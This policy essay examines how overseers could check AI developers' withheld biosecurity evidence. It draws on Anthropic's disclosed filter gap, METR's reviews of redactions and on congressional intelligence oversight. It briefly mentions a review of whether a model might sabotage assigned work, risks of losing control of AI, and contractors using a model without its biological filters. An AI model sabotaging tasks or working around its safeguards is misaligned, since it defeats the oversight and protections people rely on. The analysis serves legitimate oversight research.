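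The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the testing group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low." It added that the discovery had made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely.

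In a second failure, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best available evidence of how a developer handles bad news in biology, and it doesn't fit the suspicion of concealment very well. thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Nobody outside the company can check that presumption. Anthropic also disclosed the gap only after closing it, when publication was safer for the public and less damaging to the company.

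The February report is more instructive for an overseer. A committee that had compared its public and secret versions line by line would have found the same mistake in both, because the organization had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. Overseers trained on cases like *Reynolds* look for what an organization knows and won't tell, but catching this error would have required testing whether the filters were running, which the organization itself hadn't done.

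### Five redactions and their reasons

Most of the public evidence on redaction comes from outside biology. METR has compared private and public versions of several Anthropic reports on other risks. In October 2025, it received redacted and unredacted drafts of one report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines the redactions in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was given. The review assesses whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether secrecy was a fair balance, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. Anthropic had labeled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially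 sensitive, and thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without informing the public much about the risk, although the company could have released part of one.

Four of five redactions in a document about catastrophic risk were therefore made for commercial reasons rather than for safety. The redactions were small and labelled honestly enough, and METR's conclusions did not depend much on them. These proportions do not carry over to biology, where more of the missing text is probably dangerous.

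METR didn't assess whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared privately. California's rule on explaining redactions also doesn't cover information left out from the start.

Published evidence can also be weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found the published argument for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only that argument. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

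### Evidence that rivals could use

By November, the redactions were no longer small. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and again did not concern biology. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

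Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

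The stated reason, that disclosure would help rivals catch up, is hard to classify as commercial or safety-related. Helping rivals would hurt Anthropic's business, but Anthropic also believes the industry is moving dangerously fast, so it can regard the same disclosure as a safety problem. Both concerns may be sincere, and they lead to the same redaction. If a developer gave this reason for withholding a biology result, a reviewer would have to ask whether the developer would still want secrecy if the result were useless to competitors.

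METR's access did expose one difference between Anthropic's private and public reports. In August the public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

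The public sentence left out an important uncertainty. The omission favored the company, though it didn't make the sentence false. The same thing could easily happen in biology with a red-team score just below a threshold, and only someone who had read both versions would notice.

Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit it chose itself, read the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company on 27 November to ask for that evidence. A week later, White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues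 to assess.

### Separating hazards from business secrets

SecureBio, which does test models on biology, has published rules that address this problem. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside reviewers. Under these rules, a reviewer asks for versions of the model without safeguards and says publicly if its access was too limited to judge something important.

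SecureBio's redaction rules distinguish hazardous material from confidential business information. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material. It decides what counts as hazardous by using a set of biology requests that models ought to refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. They may not remove a result because it is unfavorable or shows how well the model performed. If anything is omitted, SecureBio states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

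These rules come close to the certifying reviewer in the twelve-developer example. The developer can't decide that its own bad result is an information hazard, and the reader learns whether the gap matters. The rules are weaker when an unfavorable result is also commercially sensitive, such as a low refusal rate that could drive away customers. SecureBio's rule would keep that result in the report, but the company could respond by giving less access next time.

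The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position for government evaluators. According to AISI, its British counterpart, it argues for maximum transparency about what a test was for and how it worked, with "selective disclosure" for things like hazardous datasets and ways around a model's safeguards, a list that doesn't include commercially embarrassing findings.

SecureBio has also reviewed a recent Anthropic Risk Report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites this as an example of how an assessor could read all the non-public data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion, and calls for the same at every major release. This is nearly the job proposed for a committee, and it concerns the same subject. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks but disclosed no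 outside assessment of its conclusion on biology, even though that conclusion depended heavily on a few people's judgment.

Some people who do this work think reviewers should publish more than a verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can tell a tough investigation from a friendly one, and companies can get away with choosing lenient evaluators. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the evidence is mostly commercially sensitive. A biology reviewer has to withhold more, but it can still help outsiders judge it by publishing how many transcripts it read, what it asked for and didn't get, and where its experts disagreed.

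### Who pays and who grants access

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it got free use of the models. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and usage credits for its research. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, does other work without charge, and refuses funding that depends on the results. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

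Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. The money would still come from the industry, so it would matter a great deal who ran the fund and chose the evaluators.

Money is probably a smaller problem than social ties and lack of independent authority. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would often have to withdraw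 from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

METR's conduct since then counts somewhat against the harshest version of this criticism. Two months later it published a finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and it made the scale of the redactions the first thing a reader sees. An evaluator can judge independently while depending on the company for everything it reads, but it can't insist on seeing material the company withholds.

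Anthropic's safety policy does not yet give an outside reviewer that right either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its Risk Reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust also had not used its power to request such a review of the August report, despite the chapter on the missing biological filters.

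## How clearance, bipartisan membership and publication power have worked

A reviewer with a legal right to a developer's evidence would still have to keep the dangerous parts secret and convince the public of the verdict. The congressional intelligence committees have worked on both problems for half a century. Their record is less encouraging than the proposal for AI assumes, partly because the members of rival parties who vouch for secret evidence sometimes share the same view of it, and partly because neither chamber has made much use of its power to publish.

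### Who needs a clearance

Members of the intelligence committees don't need security clearances, though people often describe them as "cleared." The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that the Constitution sets the qualifications for serving in Congress, and only an amendment could add a clearance requirement. By tradition, the government treats anyone who holds a constitutional office as trustworthy enough to see secrets. House members swear once in each Congress not to disclose classified information without authorization. Senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

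Employees of the Senate intelligence committee must agree under oath to follow its security rules and hold a clearance before they see anything classified. Staff elsewhere in Congress have much less access. A member's personal office can normally have only two cleared employees, and in the House those employees can't see the category of secrets that covers intelligence sources and methods. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* argues that these limits weaken oversight, because members depend on staff to read the material and explain it to them.

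Clearance investigators assess whether an applicant is loyal, honest and discreet, and look for anything that might let someone coerce them. They don't test whether the applicant can tell a dangerous virology transcript from a textbook summary. They also don't look for shares in an AI company, although that might be the most important conflict of interest for someone checking secret AI biosecurity findings.

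The people who now review AI models could also have trouble getting clearances. A federal agency has to sponsor each application, and generally only US citizens are eligible. SecureBio couldn't clear its own staff, and a panel that required clearances might have to turn away a leading virologist from Britain or the Netherlands.

Clearances would help with one part of the panel's work, comparing a developer's findings with secret intelligence about who is seeking biological weapons. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that government and industry have no established way of sharing such information. Only a few panel members would need clearances for this.

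### How laboratories vet people

Biology already has its own vetting system. In the United States, people who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins need approval under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. The FBI checks each applicant against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes some groups outright, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people under indictment for serious crimes. Approval lasts up to three years. For a shorter list of the worst of these agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, the laboratory must also assess whether the person is suitable and keep watching for warning signs.

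Unlike the clearance system, the program also requires people to have education, training or experience that fits the work. The laboratory has to register and submit to inspections. But the program controls physical material, so nobody needs its approval to read a dangerous transcript.

These rules are probably a better model than a clearance for a panel reading AI findings, because they cover a person's competence and the security of the room as well as the person's background. They can still fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. He died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. A panel should therefore give each reader only the transcripts they need.

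It is harder to find overseers who can interpret a finding than overseers who can be trusted with it. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the security nonprofit NTI, describes how easily a reader can misinterpret a biology test. Changing a single setting, such as how much reasoning the model does, can change the score, and reports don't always give the setting. NTI runs the group with Concordia AI, and it brings together evaluators from China, Europe, Britain and the United States. The group works only from public information and won't certify any model, so these specialists can't use it to examine a withheld finding.

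Amy Zegart, a political scientist, doubts that Congress will develop this kind of expertise on its own. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she argues that voters rarely reward members for work on intelligence, and that limits on committee service pushed members out as they were learning the subject. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004, but the electoral problem remains and is probably worse for virology. Committees can borrow expertise, however. The Senate committee may hire outside consultants, and a small team of its staff spent more than five years on the study of CIA detention. But the committee's chairman cared a great deal about that study, and a committee can't count on having such a chairman.

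### Why a rival's signature counts

The resolution that created the Senate committee allowed fifteen members. Eight come from four other committees, which each supply one member from each party. The party leaders choose up to seven more, and the majority gets one extra. The minority leader also picks the vice chairman, who runs the committee when the chairman is away. On most Senate committees, another member of the majority would do that. The House committee has been less evenly split. In the mid-1990s its rules allowed one party nine of the sixteen seats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

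A committee split almost evenly between the parties can still disagree. *Clayton inches closer to intelligence chief confirmation vote* (Sivak and Grinstein, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Senate committee, which now has seventeen voting members, approved Jay Clayton's nomination as Director of National Intelligence by 9 votes to 8, with Democrats opposed. Because of the split, the public can learn more from a document when both sides do sign it.

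A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much more. Suppose a developer's claim is as likely to be sound as unsound, and readers judge it independently. A friendly reader endorses every sound claim and 60% of unsound ones. A skeptical reader endorses half of the sound claims and 5% of the unsound ones.

| Who endorses the claim | Chance that the claim is sound |
|---|---|
| One friendly reader | 63% |
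| Two friendly readers | 74% |
| One skeptical reader | 91% |
| One friendly and one skeptical reader | 94% |

The skeptic's signature provides nearly all the evidence that the claim is sound, and a second friendly signature adds only a little. The skeptic's refusal is fairly weak evidence against the claim, since it still leaves about a one in three chance that the claim is sound. A refusal from the friendly reader would be the strongest evidence against it, because in this example that reader never rejects a sound claim.

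Two members from different parties provide a better check than two from the same party only if their parties want different answers. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Dianne Feinstein, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Saxby Chambliss, its Republican vice chairman, appeared together to defend the program. They had much the same view of surveillance. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

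A Republican and a Democrat who both endorsed a virology finding might be more like the two friendly readers. Members of both parties have complained about OpenAI's security breach, and neither party has an obvious stake in whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. Bipartisan membership would still make it harder for one party to use a finding against the other.

### Whose interests conflict in AI biology

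An endorsement of a developer's claim is most useful when it comes from someone inclined to doubt that claim. If the claim is that a model is dangerous, that would be someone who suspects the industry of exaggerating to impress investors or shape regulation; if the claim is that the model is safe, it would be a biosecurity expert who expected it to be dangerous. Many specialists in this field entered it because they were worried, and a panel made up only of alarmed experts would be good at checking claims of safety but less convincing when it confirmed a danger.

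Rival developers have a strong motive to expose a competitor's mistake, and they know how companies can make a model look weak in a test. But they would also learn its methods, and they share an interest in keeping the rules light. They could suggest questions for the panel to ask without seeing the answers.

Advocates of open science are most useful for judging whether secrecy is justified. Someone who thinks a transcript contains nothing new has a reason to look for the same material in published papers. If they read the transcript and still agree that the company should keep it secret, their agreement is strong evidence that secrecy is justified. They may have no special insight into whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, so a panel would need different opponents for the two decisions.

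Choosing these people is difficult because AI biology has no elected opposition. On the Senate committee, the minority leader names the vice chairman, so the majority can't pick a weak opponent for itself. For AI biology, an outside body such as the National Academies could take nominations from skeptics, biosecurity groups and open-science organizations, and give the developers no vote. Equal numbers from opposing camps, with a chair from each, would stop either side from controlling the report. The panel might then deadlock, but that would still be useful if the members published their reasons, as the biosecurity board did over H5N1.

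### How Congress can release a secret

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* reprints, lets any member of the intelligence committee request a vote on releasing information. The committee must meet within five days. If it votes to release classified information that the executive branch supplied and wants to keep secret, the process continues like this:

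1. The committee notifies the Senate's two party leaders and consults them before it notifies the President.
2. The President has five days to object, personally and in writing. He must give reasons and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in release.
3. If he doesn't object, the committee may publish. If he does, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the question to the whole Senate.
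4. The Senate considers the matter in closed session and then votes in public without revealing the information. It can approve the release, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee.

As of August 2014, the full Senate had apparently never held such a vote, according to the legal blog Point of Order (2014). Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the committee, had warned for years before Snowden's disclosures that the government was interpreting its surveillance powers in a way that would shock people. They couldn't say what the government was doing, and their warnings had little effect. A member who thinks the public should know a secret can formally seek its release (Anchorage Daily News, 2013). But the two senators would probably have lost, since most of the committee supported the program.

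The House rule is similar, and if the President objects, only the full House can allow the release. The House intelligence committee invoked the rule in January 2018 for a Republican memo criticizing the FBI's role in the investigation of Russian election interference. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that nobody had successfully used the provision before, and that the Republican majority voted at the same time against releasing the Democrats' reply. President Trump cleared the memo within days, and the reply appeared about three weeks later, with redactions. The House rule doesn't require the two sides to publish together, so a majority can release only the secrets that help its case.

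Members also have a way around both procedures, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects what they say in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its public record. A grand jury's attempt to question one of his aides led to *Gravel v. United States* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated the reading as protected legislative work. The Court refused to extend that protection to Gravel's arrangement with Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print the papers.

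A member who read a viral protocol aloud in a committee hearing would therefore be safe from prosecution and from a suit by the developer. The member's own chamber could punish them, and both chambers' ethics committees can investigate leaks of intelligence, but by then anyone could have copied the protocol.

### How the Senate investigated CIA detention

The committee's largest attempt to check an agency's claims against its secret files began with two discoveries. The CIA had been detaining and harshly interrogating terrorism suspects since 2002, but only the committee's chairman and vice chairman knew the details until September 2006, when the other members were told hours before President Bush announced the program. In December 2007, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence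 Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, recalled that the CIA's director told the committee he would have provided the tapes if it had asked, although nobody on the committee had known they existed.

In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. It wanted the CIA to send documents to the Senate, as agencies had done in earlier inquiries, but the CIA insisted that staff read them at a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. Feinstein (2014) reported in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* that CIA contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before the committee's staff could see them, and that the documents arrived without an index. She also reported that in 2010 the CIA removed about 920 documents or pages it had already provided, first denied doing so, and later apologized.

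In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's side of the network for signs that staff had obtained an internal CIA review. According to Feinstein, that review acknowledged some of the wrongdoing that the agency's official response disputed. The CIA (2014) wrote to her that the documents already appeared to be on the committee's side and that it needed to finish a security review to find out how they got there. That July the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the CIA director apologized.

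The committee had cleared staff and a legal right to information, yet the CIA still controlled the room where they worked. A developer that made overseers read transcripts on its own computers could also see what they searched for and remove files. It would have a decent reason to require its own computers, because sending copies of a hazardous transcript elsewhere gives thieves another place to steal it from. An independent custodian could hold one copy and log every change, much as a Geneva nonprofit now holds the sensitive data on redesigned proteins.

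### Three votes and two reports

Bipartisan support for the study weakened quickly. In 2009 the attorney general widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations, and the committee's Republican vice chairman, Kit Bond, withdrew the minority from the study. The investigation also stopped staff from interviewing CIA employees, so they relied on documents and on interviews that others had conducted.

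In December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages by 9 votes to 6. Feinstein called the vote bipartisan, though only one Republican, Olympia Snowe, had joined the Democrats. In April 2014 the committee voted to seek the release of a summary, by 12 to 3 according to Feinstein's later count, although *SSCI Votes to Release Parts of Detention and Interrogation Report* (Bennett, 2014) gave the vote as 11 to 3 on the day. On Feinstein's figures, at least four members of the minority voted to publish, including some who rejected the findings. Six Republicans signed a dissenting account that came out with the report. Members who disagree about findings may therefore still agree that the public should see both accounts.

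The CIA's main claim was that harsh interrogation produced intelligence it could not have got in any other way. To test this, the staff used the agency's own definition of success and examined 20 cases the agency had offered as proof. They concluded that none of the 20 supported the claim. In some, the information had come from another source, and in others the supposed plot had never been a real threat. The same method would suit AI well. A panel could check whether a developer's strongest evidence for a safety claim meets the developer's own threshold.

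### The dispute over 15 percent

The committee chose not to use section 8. It sent the summary to the White House and asked the executive branch to declassify it. The summary came back with redactions on 1 August 2014. In *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*, Clapper (2014), then Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had declassified more than 85% of the summary and that half the redactions were in footnotes. He said he was confident that the public would get a full view of the report.

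Four days later Feinstein answered that the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts" behind the findings (Bennett, 2014, *Senator Feinstein*). According to The Intercept (2014), officials had removed proof that information credited to torture had come from other sources. They had also blacked out the pseudonyms used for junior CIA officers, whose real names the committee had agreed years earlier to leave out. With the pseudonyms, a reader could see when the same officer appeared in several episodes.

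Clapper's percentage and Feinstein's complaint could both be accurate. A report can keep 85% of its words and lose most of its evidence, especially if that evidence is in the footnotes. The share of a document that a developer redacts is therefore a poor guide to how much the redactions matter.

The two sides negotiated for four months over more than 400 passages. The committee published the summary on 9 December 2014 with 7% still redacted, together with the Republicans' views. The CIA published its own response. The full study, which had grown to 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes, stayed classified.

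It's hard to tell how much section 8 contributed. The White House knew the committee could try to publish without its consent, which may have encouraged it to compromise. But Feinstein was also refusing to release a version she considered misleading, and the administration had said it wanted the report to come out. She had little time left, too, because Republicans had won the Senate that November and would take over the committee in January.

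### Publishing a verdict instead of the evidence

An override like section 8 is most useful when an agency hides wrongdoing behind a claim of secrecy. The public may badly need the exact facts, and without an override the agency would have the final word. In biology, the danger is that a majority could misjudge a transcript and publish it, and a later majority could not take it back. The members voting on release might also not know which paragraph contained the dangerous step.

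Section 8 as written would also work badly for a developer's secrets, because the most dangerous material would have the least protection. The steps that let the President object apply only to classified information that came from the executive branch, and most withheld AI findings are neither classified nor from the executive branch. If the Senate committee obtained an unclassified transcript from a company, it could apparently publish it by a simple majority vote, and neither the President nor the company would get five days to object.

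A narrower power would let overseers publish their conclusions, but not the hazardous evidence, over the developer's objection. They would also have the right to say whether the missing material changes those conclusions, as SecureBio already does under its own rules. Feinstein did much like this in August 2014, when she told the public that the redactions had damaged the report, without revealing any secrets. Her statement helped to start four months of bargaining.

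Wyden and Udall had also told the public that something was wrong, but they couldn't name the program or say what it did. A panel on AI biology would need the right to publish specifics. To take an invented example, it might say, "The company states that its model gives experts no significant help. We read 40 graded sessions, and in nine of them the help was significant." Readers would learn which claim is wrong and by how much, without being shown any biology.

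Occasionally even the conclusion would be hazardous, such as when it pointed to a weakness that the developer hadn't fixed. Under section 8, a President who objects to disclosure must do so personally, in writing, with reasons and within five days. A similar rule could give a developer's chief executive five days to argue, in a signed statement, that a conclusion was too dangerous to publish. An independent biologist could then decide whether to delay it and for how long. The signature would show who was responsible for the objection if the stated danger later turned out to be a commercial worry.

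The narrow power allows publication of only a verdict on a virology transcript, so the public has to trust whoever wrote the verdict. The Senate's summary gave readers more to check, because they could compare its 20 cases with the CIA's reply and decide for themselves.

### Can the public trust secret overseers?

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, thinks this kind of trust is hard to justify. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that because overseers work in secret, the public can't tell whether they are diligent, lazy or too close to the agency. Giving legislators access shifts the problem to them without solving it. He thinks unauthorized disclosures are often the more effective check, though he worries about leakers' motives.

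Leaks are a worse remedy in biology, since an angry employee might release a dangerous protocol while exposing wrongdoing. Overseers can partly answer Sagar's objection by publishing the same details of their own work that an outside reviewer could safely disclose. Outsiders will also be able to check some of the panel's verdicts later, because the panel could release the old evidence once a treatment exists or a developer fixes a weakness. But a panel would build a reputation for sound judgment slowly this way, and the evidence behind the most dangerous findings might never be safe to release.

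In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets, which outsiders know are being kept from them, from deep secrets, which outsiders don't know exist. He suggests judging depth by how many people know a secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A bipartisan committee makes a secret shallower on most of these measures, but only if the agency tells the committee about it. The destroyed videotapes, for example, were a deep secret even to the CIA's overseers.

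Anthropic's disabled biological filters were an even deeper secret, because the company didn't know they were disabled, so no duty to report could have revealed the problem. For secrets that a developer does know about, an oversight panel could require a list of every biology test, including unfinished and abandoned ones, with the date, the model and a one-line description. An alarming result could then stay secret, but the panel would know that it existed. To leave a test off the list, a company would have to hide it from its own employees and contractors or rely on all of them to stay quiet.
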